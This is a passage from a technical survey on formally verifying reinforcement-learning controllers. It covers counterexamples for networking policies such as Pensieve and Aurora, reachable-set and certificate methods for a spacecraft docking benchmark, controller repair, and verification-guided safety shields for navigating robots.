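Eliyahu and colleagues found that verifying the fourth property took longer as k grew: seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. For k of 9 and 10, the tool gave no answer within 24 hours. Each further step adds 48 ReLUs to the query.

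For each k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a short video that Pensieve's policy streams at the lowest quality from the second chunk to the end, even though every chunk downloads faster than it plays. The longest of these videos lasts 36 seconds. The opposite failure, choosing high bitrates throughout on a poor connection, did not occur for any of these k. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible, since it heavily penalises interruptions in playback.

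Amir and colleagues then proved a narrow version of this second property with k = 1, in about 20 minutes. It excludes only the highest bitrate, and it gives all eight recorded chunks the same download time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The proof therefore covers only 111 possible download times and does not apply to connections with fluctuating speeds.

DeepRM should wait when the cluster is full, but whiRL found cases in which it tries to start a job anyway. DeepRM did pass a test in which resources were free and it was supposed to start a job. Amir and colleagues traced both results to the same bias with a single proof that took a few seconds. When the queue is full of identical jobs, the network prefers starting job 2 to waiting, whatever the level of resource use.

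### Broad ranges instead of chosen points

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that checks like the one on Pensieve cover only the few situations that an expert thought to specify. Their *symbolic* properties instead compare two decisions of the same policy π:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d, for every input x in a broad range and every allowed change s.

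For *robustness*, s is a small change to any of the inputs and f is the size of the resulting change in the action. For *monotonicity*, s moves selected inputs in one direction and f measures how far the action moves the wrong way. For example, a faster connection should not make Pensieve choose a much lower bitrate. Neither property requires knowing the best action in any state. The tool, diffRL, again places two copies of the network side by side, but here they represent two similar situations rather than two successive moments.

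Verifiers perform poorly when the highest-scoring action isn't fixed in advance, so diffRL sends a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. In the Pensieve example, a drop of three or more bitrate levels counts as a violation, which gives six pairs. The property fails exactly when at least one of the six queries is satisfiable. Each query had a ten-minute time limit.

Most Pensieve queries received a definite answer when each input could vary over the middle 60% to 80% of its range, but many more timed out over the full range. Zangooei and colleagues also checked versions of the network saved during training. In the larger of two networks, violations of the bitrate property became rarer with training, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been proved safe had violations after further training. A proof therefore has to be repeated after every update to the weights.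 Another option is to verify during training, as is done for the congestion controller Canopy, according to *CCLab* (2026).

Pensieve networks with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but verification left about 45% fewer queries undecided for the smaller network.

Zangooei and colleagues also tested CMARS, which divides the radio capacity of a mobile network among groups of users. In one counterexample with hardly any network traffic, changing inputs scaled from 0 to 1 by at most 0.001 raised an allocation from 3 units to 29. With 15 possible allocations, a version with three hidden layers had substantially more violations than one with two.

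The study compared three solvers: Marabou, α,β-CROWN, and Gurobi with each undecided ReLU encoded as an on/off variable.

- On the two-layer CMARS networks, only Gurobi settled every query.
- On the three-layer network with 15 allocations, Gurobi timed out on some queries and Marabou found up to 30% more violations.
- On the three-layer network with 30 allocations, α,β-CROWN finished every query.
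- On the larger Pensieve network, which Marabou could not process, only one of the other two solvers decided about 60% of the settled queries. On the smaller network the share was about 35%.

These results are a reason to run several solvers on the same property, but the ranking may depend on hardware. The study lists only a CPU, while α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU in the 2026 competition.

For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, all three solvers proved three symbolic properties over the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full ranges, only Gurobi finished, and it found violations of all three properties. The proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the input space's volume, and they leave out the ends of the ranges, where a connection with no loss and minimum delay lies.

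A policy can pass these checks and still be bad. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network that always outputs the same action is perfectly robust and monotone.

### Traffic in place of physics

Aurora's transition relation shifts the history and records the latest decision, but it does not model link capacity, buffers or other senders. The next loss and delay readings can take any value the property allows, whatever rate Aurora has chosen. A correct proof would therefore hold for any traffic, including conditions that never occurred in the emulated networks used for training.

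However, a counterexample may depend on readings that no real link would produce. The counterexample in which Aurora slows to a very low sending rate is believable, because a sender that slows down on an uncongested link keeps measuring low delay and no loss. The one with fluctuating loss is harder to judge, because the relation doesn't show whether any link and mix of traffic would produce that sequence. The symbolic checks have the same weakness, since they include histories that Aurora's own decisions might make impossible.

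The relation also limits what anyone can prove. If it allows the next loss reading to take any value, no one can prove that a policy keeps loss below 5%. Such a proof would require assumptions about capacity, buffers and competing traffic, and the result would hold only on links that satisfy them. For a physical plant such as a spacecraft, the equations of motion constrain the next state, so a tool can compute the reachable set.

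The published checks cover only the network, although Eliyahu and colleagues note that some of these systems already have hand-written rules that override it when it might choose badly. Such rules could remove some of the counterexamples, and whiRL could include them in the transition relation. The checks are also limited to networks without internal memory. Aurora's input includes a window of past observations, so shifting that window is enough to connect one step to the next. A policy with memory would also need its hidden state in the transition relation.

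## A spacecraft docking controller: reachable sets, certificates and repair

The 2D docking problem in ARCH-COMP looks like an easy case for a tool that computes reachable sets. An active spacecraft, the deputy, approaches a passive one, the chief. The state consists of four numbers: the deputy's position (x, y) relative to the chief and its velocity (vx, vy). With thrusts Fx and Fy, a standard linear approximation gives the accelerations

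ax = 3n²x + 2n·vy + Fx/m
ay = −2n·vx + Fy/m,

where m = 12 kg is the deputy's mass and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief orbits. The orbital terms matter little here. At 100 metres they contribute less than 0.001 m/s², while a thrust of 1 newton contributes 0.083 m/s².

Sasaki and colleagues describe the policy, which comes from reinforcement learning. It reads the four numbers once per second and outputs the two thrusts, which then stay constant until the next reading. It has two hidden layers of 256 units each, and the units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of a ReLU. The requirement is a speed limit that becomes stricter as the deputy gets closer:

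√(vx² + vy²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²).

The speed limit has to hold for 40 seconds, or 40 decisions, from every start with x and y between 70 and 106 metres and vx and vy between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. A spacecraft that obeys the limit travels at most about 20 metres in that time, so the benchmark covers the beginning of the approach, not the docking itself.

### Why reachable sets grow

A closed-loop tool alternates between two operations. It bounds the thrusts that the policy can command anywhere in the current set of states, and then it moves the set forward through the equations of motion. The over-approximation can grow dramatically from step to step, even in a system that is perfectly stable. Take a single number x, with

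next x = x + u and u = −0.5x.

Each step halves x, so a set of starting values between −1 and 1 shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the tool passes on only the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and drops the information about how u depends on x. It must then include the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, so its new range is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed width has grown to about 58 times the starting width, while the true width has shrunk to about 0.001 times the starting width.

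A *Taylor model* keeps the dependence by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval for the remaining error. If s is the starting value, the tool records x = s and u = −0.5s, so x + u is exactly 0.5s.

A trained network is not exactly linear, so some error always remains. Suppose the tool can show only that u lies within 0.01 of −0.5x. If it gives each new error its own symbol, later steps halve the old errors too, and their total stays below 0.02. But if it puts all errors into one plain interval, that interval grows by half at each step, as the naive bounds do, and gains another 0.01, reaching about 1.1 after ten steps and more than 200,000 after 40.

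*Polynomial zonotopes* can keep the errors separate. Such a set contains all values of a polynomial whose variables each range from −1 to 1. Some variables represent the starting state, and the tool can add others for new errors, but each addition makes the set's representation larger. With one new variable for every hidden unit, the docking loop would add 20,480 over 40 steps. A tool therefore has to merge variables at some point, which again loses information about dependence.

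The tools in ARCH-COMP combine these techniques. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes, which have only linear terms, for the network. CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds on the network into Taylor models of the plant. Many tools also split the starting set into pieces. For a quadrotor benchmark, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

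*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) joins all the time steps into a single graph, so that a bound on a late state can be expressed directly in terms of the starting state. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to the whole graph and can split a unit of the policy or the range of a state at any step.

### What happened in the 2026 comparison

CORA ran for 95 seconds on the docking problem without proving or disproving the requirement. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set exploded. JuliaReach could not prove the requirement either, but it succeeded in about 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, to between −0.14 and 0.14 m/s. The report lists no docking result for the other two tools, CROWN-Reach and immrax.

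Sasaki and colleagues, who organised the comparison, blame the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one among the 12 benchmarks. They consider the plant and the policy fairly simple. Their explanation is probably incomplete, because an exploding reachable set is useless for proving any speed limit, linear or not, and JuliaReach handled the same nonlinear formula once the velocities were smaller.

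The formula can also be made piecewise linear with almost no loss of precision. The length of a vector equals its largest projection over all directions. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses 400 evenly spaced directions and takes the largest projection, which is at most 0.003% too small. Dividing it by cos(π/400) gives an equally tight upper bound. The encoding needs many absolute values and maximums, so it may not suit every tool.

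Another reason may be that some starts are already close to the speed limit. In the corner where x and y are both 70 metres, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest start is 0.396 m/s, a margin of about 0.007 m/s. If the tool overestimates the thrust in the direction of motion by 0.09 newtons, this margin disappears within the first second. Halving the starting velocities raises the margin in that corner to 0.205 m/s, about 28 times as large. JuliaReach's partial success therefore covers the same positions but leaves out the starts that are hardest to prove safe.

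### A certificate instead of 40 steps

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoid following the loop forward. They train a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. Let π be the policy and f the plant, and choose constants α > β and ε > 0. V is a certificate if

1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x,
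2. V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, and
3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

V starts at no more than β and falls by at least ε at every step until the spacecraft reaches the goal. It therefore never climbs to α, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. Because V has a lower bound ψ, the spacecraft must reach the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps. The same inequalities prove that the spacecraft both obeys the speed limit and docks. The verifier needs only one copy of the policy and two of V, however long the run lasts.

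The time limit in this proof is very weak. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so even if V never fell below 0, the bound would be 10 million steps, or almost four months at one step per second. In their simulations, most policies docked after 50 to 60 steps on average.

To find V, they first train a policy by reinforcement learning. They then adjust the policy and V together until the first two inequalities hold at every sampled state, aiming for a decrease of 10⁻⁴ per step to leave a margin for the states between samples. Next, the verifier Marabou searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, they add nearby points to the samples and train again. The final certificate therefore applies to the adjusted policy, not the original one.

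Some policies need this extra training because they usually break the speed limit without it. Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of each policy before any certificate training. Policies with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 units docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 11%, 30% and 5% of runs, respectively.

**Filtering** makes V easier to train. Simple formulas describe the goal and the unsafe region, so a wrapper around the network can test for them and return a fixed value, −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region. The third inequality then holds automatically. Without the fixed goal value, an untrained network might assign a high value to a goal state, and a step into the goal would then seem to violate the second inequality. With the filter in place, the verifier checks states outside both regions with V ≤ β. From each of them, the next state must not be unsafe, and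 it must either be in the goal or have a V at least ε lower.

**Composition** divides the approach into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. The first pair covers a small square around the chief. The second pair starts from a larger square, and its goal is to reach any state that the first certificate covers. When the spacecraft reaches such a state, a switch changes from the second policy to the first. More pairs can extend the chain outward. The switch adds little to the proof because the verifier can check each pair separately and each handover happens after finitely many steps.

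In the experiments, the spacecraft starts at rest with x and y between −a and a metres. It must reach a square with 0.7-metre sides around the chief, obey the speed limit and stay within a + 1 metres on each axis. Mandal and colleagues ran five trials per method, each limited to 12 hours. For composed certificates, the counts in the table are for trials of the outermost stage.

| a (metres) | No filter | Filter | Filter and composition |
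|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not reported |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not reported |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The largest composed certificate has five stages and reaches a = 11. It took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five trials at each stage.

These proofs go beyond the benchmark by covering the whole approach up to docking, but the problem is otherwise much smaller. The policies have two layers of 20 ReLUs, and the spacecraft starts at rest, at most 16 metres from the chief. In the benchmark it starts at least 99 metres away and may already be close to the speed limit. The certificate also covers the state only at whole time steps, so it doesn't rule out a brief violation between them.

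Other methods did worse on this small problem. Mandal and colleagues divided the state space into a grid and looked for cycles that would keep the spacecraft from docking. Even with small cells, they found false cycles, because the motion of a nearly stationary spacecraft is hard to predict. Their first attempts at k-induction also failed, because the spacecraft often makes elaborate manoeuvres when it is already close to the chief on one axis. They later proved eventual docking by k-induction after changing the training to suit the proof. Among other changes, they rewarded the policy for reducing |x| + |y| instead of the straight-line distance, to match the property they used for the induction.

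### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed reachability analysis produces a set that overlaps the unsafe states. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use this information to decide which of the controller's actions to change. Their method, ReachECO, is named after the "engineering change orders" that chip designers use to patch an existing circuit.

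The obvious repair is to block the last action before the violation, but by then it may be too late. One of their test problems, a car following another, shows why. The controller decides every 0.1 seconds, and the car can reduce its closing speed by at most 100 m/s². (This is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the numbers are not those of a real car.) Suppose the gap is 3.8 metres, the closing speed is 20 m/s, and the controller coasts for one step before braking as hard as it can:

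| Time (seconds) | Gap (metres) | Closing speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 20 | coast |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 20 | full braking |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 | full braking |

The collision happens during the third step, but blocking the third action would not prevent it, because full braking is already the best choice. The second action was also the best available, and a one-step check would not flag it because the cars have not touched at 0.2 seconds. The first action is the mistake, since full braking from the start would remove all the closing speed within 2 metres and leave a gap of 1.8 metres.

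The states at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds belong to the *losing set*, which contains all states from which no sequence of available actions can prevent a violation. For the car it has a simple formula: at closing speed v, every gap of v²/200 metres or less is lost. For most systems nobody knows the losing set, and for sufficiently general ones no algorithm can compute it exactly. ReachECO therefore starts with the unsafe states alone and adds lost states as it finds them:

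1. It computes the reachable set step by step, as a collection of boxes.
2. If the motion from some box can touch an unsafe state or end in a known losing state, it looks for a different action that avoids both.
3. If it finds none, it *backtracks* to the preceding box. There it needs an action after which every possible next box has a safe action as well. Each further step back adds one more step to this requirement.
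4. If all the actions it may use lead from a box into the losing set, it adds the box to that set, so later searches can stop there.
5. Once every failure has a solution, a constraint solver combines them. Two solutions may demand different actions in the same situation, and then the search has to backtrack further.
6. It changes the controller and repeats the analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

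The method either produces a proof for the repaired controller or returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that it finds a repair whenever the actions it tries include one that passes the same over-approximate analysis, as long as the constraint solver doesn't time out.

In a version of the car problem with starting gaps of up to 30 metres, learning the losing set cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 seconds to 29. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact losing set, the time fell to 3 seconds. For gaps of up to 100 metres, again with the losing set supplied, retraining a controller of the same type until it passed verification changed its output in 97% of states, while ReachECO changed it in 8%.

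### Docking with lookup tables

Kresse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three controllers for the docking problem. The controllers consist of small lookup tables rather than tanh networks, and a chip can implement the tables directly as a logic circuit. Each controller first compares each of its four inputs with 161 thresholds. This divides the state space into about 690 million cells, and the controller outputs one fixed pair of thrusts for each cell.

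This design removes the main source of growth in the reachable set. The analysis splits every box at the cell boundaries, so each piece has a single known thrust and there is no network to bound. In the earlier example with next x = x + u, a piece inside one cell would move without growing, whereas the naive bounds grow by half. Bak and Tran got the same benefit for ACAS Xu by rounding the state before each call to a network.

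The search for alternative actions would be expensive if it tried every possible thrust. ReachECO instead takes its suggestions from a simple backup controller that steers toward the chief at 0.15 m/s. It repaired or verified all three controllers:

| Controller | Simulated runs without violation, before repair | Cells changed | Lookup tables added | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 50 | 15 minutes |
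| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | about 6,400 | 65 minutes |

Unlike Controller 2, Controller 1 needed repair, although none of its 1,000 simulated runs broke the speed limit. Its five cells may contain rare failures that the simulation missed, or they may be false alarms caused by over-approximation.

Controller 3 was plainly unsafe, and its repair changed less than 0.001% of all cells. The patch still nearly doubles the size of the circuit, which originally had about 6,900 lookup tables. A cruder patch would change every cell from which a single step can break the limit, even those the spacecraft never reaches. Kresse and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 120,000 tables for controller 3. Across the three controllers, the search had to go back a second step 21 times, so a repair that looks only one step ahead would not have been enough.

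The requirement is harder than the benchmark's. Starting positions extend to 120 metres on each axis instead of 106, with the same range of velocities. The speed limit applies until the spacecraft docks, so the analysis covers more than 850 steps instead of 40. The limit also applies between decisions. The goal is the same 0.7-metre square that Mandal and colleagues use.

However, the proofs concern different controllers, so they do not settle the benchmark. Kresse and colleagues also simulated the benchmark's tanh policy. They found no violation in 1,000 runs from their larger starting region, but 4.8% of runs from a circle of radius 130 metres broke the limit. Their method relies on a fixed action in each cell, so it cannot repair that policy. Lookup tables may be easier to verify for a project that can choose its controller, and the unrepaired ones earned nearly the same reward as the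 tanh policy.

Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired controller to a shield computed in advance and built into the circuit. The patch overrides the original action only in the listed cells, so the spacecraft needs no safety calculation during flight. A safety filter, by contrast, would check the thrust at every step and possibly correct it. The final proof covers the controller and its patch together.

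## A navigating robot with a shield that runs only where needed

A separate shield, unlike the patch built into the repaired docking controllers, takes computing time at every step, even if the policy rarely makes a mistake. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used verification to find the inputs for which the policy needs no checking, and ran the shield only on the rest.

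They studied two simulated tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around an arena with walls and obstacles until it reaches a target. Its policy has eight inputs: the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, the agent's position and the target's position. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and one output for each direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output y, by a distance of 0.055y. If d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction, the requirement is

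0.055y ≤ d, for every possible input.

In mapless navigation, a robot must reach a target in an unknown arena. It observes seven lidar readings, 30 degrees apart, and the distance and direction of the target. The policy has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Five similar requirements limit these speeds when a lidar reading is short. They can't rule out every collision, because an obstacle may stand between two lidar rays.

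### A clean test record and a slow shield

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for each task, varying only the random seed, and selected the five best. In Particle World, these five reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 trials. The verifier still found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of policies the researchers analysed was safe on the whole input space.

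Corsi and colleagues list collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% for the same policies without a shield, which makes the clean record less surprising. If these are percentages of runs, even the worst of the five unshielded policies has a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

With a shield that checked every action, the robot had no collisions. The shield overrode 5% to 11% of the actions, far more than expected from the number of collisions without it, perhaps because a blocked policy often proposes the same move again. The running time was 31 to 40 times as long as without a shield.

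This factor depends on the size of the shield, which contained 1,000 formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). These describe sequences of states and actions, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Classical shields work only with true-or-false statements. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) describes the extension that Corsi and colleagues used, in which formulas can also compare numbers, as in 0.055y ≤ d. Synthesizing such a shield means solving a game against the environment. A strategy wins if it satisfies the formula whatever the sensor readings are, and the shield uses a winning strategy to correct the policy.

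### The five stages

The method prepares the shield in four stages before deployment and applies it in the fifth:

1. A tool called ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes and uses random samples to label each box as safe or unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou checks every box with the label "safe". If it finds a counterexample, the label changes to "unsafe".
3. A clustering algorithm merges unsafe boxes into larger ones. In Particle World there were about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, and searching through them at every step would use up much of the time saved. A merged box may include some safe inputs, for which the shield then runs unnecessarily, but it leaves out no unsafe ones.
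4. A solver turns the unsafe boxes into a logical formula and simplifies it.
5. While the agent runs, a program tests whether the current input lies in the unsafe part. If it does, the shield checks the action and replaces it if necessary. Otherwise the agent carries out the policy's action directly.

In stage 2, the published pseudocode relabels a box as unsafe only if Marabou finds a counterexample, but each query has a three-hour limit. For the guarantee to hold, a box must also count as unsafe if Marabou runs out of time on it.

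### Why it is hard to find all unsafe inputs

Ordinary verification looks for one unsafe input, but stage 1 must find all of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that even counting them is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as the assignments that make a logical formula true. The proof uses Katz and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. This translation preserves the number of solutions, so any fast method for counting a network's violations would also quickly count a formula's solutions.

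In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that listing all the regions is also #P-hard, because a complete list gives the count. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true count. Exact counting took more than three hours for each of two small networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 ReLUs.

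ε-ProVe, which the same paper introduces, needed less than half a second for each of these networks. It found 78.5% of one input space to be safe, compared with an exact value of 79.1%. The tool draws n random inputs from a box. If all of them satisfy the requirement, it labels the box safe, and if all violate it, unsafe. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and tests both parts, down to a minimum size.

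Because it relies on samples, ε-ProVe can miss violations. If a fraction p of a box is unsafe, the probability that all n samples miss the unsafe part is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5% and the usual n = 3,500, this probability is about 2 in 100 million. Even among 10,000 boxes, the chance that at least one such box passes is below 0.1%. The tool therefore guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of any "safe" box is unsafe. But if 0.01% of a box is unsafe, the samples have a 70% chance of missing that part, and an agent can still enter it, so Marabou has to check the boxes afterwards.

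### Exact and approximate enumeration

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares four ways of listing the inputs for which a policy chooses a particular action. The comparison's figures come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which introduced one of the four methods, RF-ProVe. RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on random inputs, collects the boxes that seem to contain only the desired inputs, and tests these boxes with fresh samples. Another method, PREMAP, uses sound bounds, so its boxes contain no undesired inputs.

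The table shows how much of the true region each method covered and how long it took. The targets were 90% for VerticalCAS and Dubins Rejoin (an aerospace control task) and 75% for the other two.

| Method | Wrong inputs included | VerticalCAS | Cartpole | Lunar Lander | Dubins Rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 100%, 6,352 s | did not scale | did not scale | did not scale |
| PREMAP | none | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 75.5%, 32.4 s | 75.1%, 85.4 s | 78.7%, 656 s |
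| ε-ProVe | up to 0.5% | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.5%, 12.2 s | 85.0%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | up to 0.3% | 90.5%, 0.3 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s | 75.6%, 59 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

For Dubins Rejoin, PREMAP produced 1,002 boxes, and ε-ProVe produced 4,929 before it ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe produced only 136. A selective shield has to look up the current input at every step, so a list as short as RF-ProVe's could reduce the need for clustering. But RF-ProVe's boxes would still need to be checked with a sound method, unlike PREMAP's.

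### What the selective shield saved

The running times below are multiples of the time without a shield, and the ranges cover five policies for each task.

| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, shield always on | 31 to 40 | 4.4 to 4.8 |
| Running time, selective shield | 13 to 22 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Steps with the selective shield active | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

The selective shield reduced the running time by 41% to 65% in Particle World and by 20% to 67% in mapless navigation. For Particle World, Marabou's checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, and the rest of the preparation took a few minutes.

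All of these running times come from an incomplete version of the method. Corsi and colleagues left out stage 4 because the simplified formula was slightly slower to evaluate than the list of boxes. For mapless navigation, they also skipped Marabou's check to save time, so the results for that task are based only on sampling.

The lookup also takes time. For one mapless policy, the shield was active in only 1.3% of steps, but the running time was still 1.6 times the original. The shield calls alone would account for a factor of about 1.05, so most of the rest probably comes from the lookup. The savings are also averages, so a robot that has to choose an action within a fixed time still needs a processor fast enough for the steps in which the shield runs.

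### Which guarantee the combination has

Let φ be a requirement on a single input and the resulting action. The policy satisfies φ for every input in the verified boxes, and the shield ensures φ in the remaining ones. Together the boxes cover the input space, so the shielded policy always satisfies φ, although the policy alone does not.

This argument works only if the verifier and the shield use the same φ. Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a given margin. Under that rule, a "safe" box can contain inputs for which the wrong action wins narrowly, and the shield is off there. A strict proof would have to count those inputs as violations too.

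In Particle World, no step under φ is longer than the free distance in its direction. This rules out collisions over a whole run if the sensors are exact and the obstacles don't move. In mapless navigation, φ doesn't rule out collisions, because there are gaps between the lidar rays.

The shielded policy is not guaranteed to reach the target, because the shield may choose safe actions that are poor for the task. A policy that usually reaches the target on its own could get stuck once the shield starts correcting it.

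If the policy is retrained, stages 1 to 4 must be repeated, including the hours of verification. The shield remains valid because it is synthesized from the requirement φ, not from the network. Corsi and colleagues list a single synthesis time of 2.7 seconds for all five Particle World policies. A retrained policy can therefore run with the shield always on until the new analysis is complete. A change to φ requires both a new shield and new boxes.

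Requirements that span several steps are harder to handle. For example, if an agent must never choose the same action three times in a row, the current input alone doesn't determine which actions are allowed, so the boxes would need the last two actions as additional inputs. The shield would also have to record actions while it is inactive.

Another difficulty is that an action can satisfy the requirement now but make a later violation unavoidable. A shield that takes over after such an action is too late, as full braking was in the car example. Marabou would therefore have to prove that the policy's actions never lead to a state from which the shield has no winning strategy. This query involves the next state, so it requires a model of the plant as well as the network.

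### The same idea for much larger policies

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies selective shielding to robots that use large pretrained networks to act on camera images and instructions in everyday language. These networks are far too big to verify, so the paper's system, FEARL, divides the policy in two. The large part processes the images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. The small part, which has two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from the context and the readings of a few safety sensors, such as lidar distances or the robot's position.

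The analysis covers only the small part, but for all possible context values, so a mistake by the large network cannot invalidate the result. The large network can also change without a new analysis, as long as the small part stays the same. However, the requirements can only mention what the safety sensors measure, so they cannot include, for example, a rule that a glass should not stand near the edge of a table.

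FEARL uses ε-ProVe to certify part of the small network's input space and runs the shield elsewhere. With the shield, none of the policies broke a requirement in the simulated tests:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Actions overridden | Success without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0% | 0.09% | 100%, 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
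| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

SmolVLA is an existing model that turns images and language into robot actions. The shield replaced about one in 90 of its actions, but its success rate fell by 12 percentage points. SmolVLA had the largest certified share of the three robot policies, so a large share doesn't ensure that the shield causes little disruption. The disruption depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified part and what it tries to do there.

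Unlike the Particle World experiment, FEARL has no sound check after the sampling. Corsi, Kim and Fox instead prove a bound on the violation rate that holds with high confidence:

violation rate ≤ ρ · D · μ.

Here ρ is the permitted unsafe fraction of the certified inputs (0.5%), μ is the certified share of the input space, and D is the highest density of the robot's visits relative to visits spread evenly over the space. The indoor policy with the custom network has 23 inputs, so if the robot used only half the range of each, D would be at least 2²³, or about 8 million, and the bound would be far above 100%. The bound therefore adds little to the experimental finding of no violations. A Marabou check of the certified boxes could give a stronger guarantee, although it may be slow with up to 128 context values.

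In 18 runs on a real indoor robot, the collision rate was 27.8% without the shield and zero with it, while the success rate was 61.1% in both cases. For this test, the researchers reduced the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100. A box that is 0.5% unsafe then has about a 61% chance of passing, so the stated confidence of 97.6% cannot apply to each box separately. The researchers define it for the certified volume as a whole.

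In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use the unsafe regions from ε-ProVe to design a filter that corrects speeds by solving an optimisation problem. In ten test runs per policy on a real robot, the collision rate fell from about 25% to zero.

### Noise instead of a shield

The Particle World proof assumes that the measured distance d is correct. If the sensor can overstate it by up to e, the requirement becomes 0.055y ≤ d − e, and the boxes and the shield have to be recomputed. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, deal with sensor noise directly and use no shield. Their method, VIA, trains a policy to limit the number of steps that the robot spends within 0.5 metres of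 an obstacle in its worst runs. After training, they calculate how far noise can change the policy's actions.

The tool POLAR bounds the policy's outputs by passing Taylor models through the network and approximating each activation function by a polynomial with an error bound. The policy has 26 inputs, including 20 lidar values, and its hidden layers are only 26 units wide so that POLAR can handle them. For a state that the robot has visited, POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on the forward and turning speeds when every input can vary by up to 0.01. In simulation, the ranges were on average 0.019 m/s wide for forward speed and 0.087 radians per second wide for turning speed.

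The proof covers only these bounds. To judge whether a state is safe, He and colleagues take the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, simulate the nine combinations for one control step, and check for collisions. They state that this is a sampled test, not a proof of closed-loop safety. It takes about 2.5 seconds per state, which is too slow to run while the robot is driving. It also covers only the states in the recorded runs, whereas the Particle World analysis covers the whole input space.

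The "safety rate" is the share of visited states that pass the test. He and colleagues compared VIA with six other training methods, including TD3, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, and RCPO, which penalises the average cost:

| Training method | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

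RCPO has a lower average cost than VIA but more collisions and a lower safety rate. He and colleagues conclude that average cost can hide risks. The same table shows that the safety rate can hide them too, because TD3 has a higher safety rate than RCPO despite almost four times as many collisions.

Tests on a real robot showed the same pattern. In 500 runs, VIA's collision rate rose to 8.0%, but its safety rate was 99.2%, practically the same as in simulation. Judging by the verification times, a run has about 90 states on average, so a safety rate of 99.2% means almost one failed state per run. One failed state can be enough to cause a collision, but it barely changes an average over all states.

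## A safety filter that corrects every action

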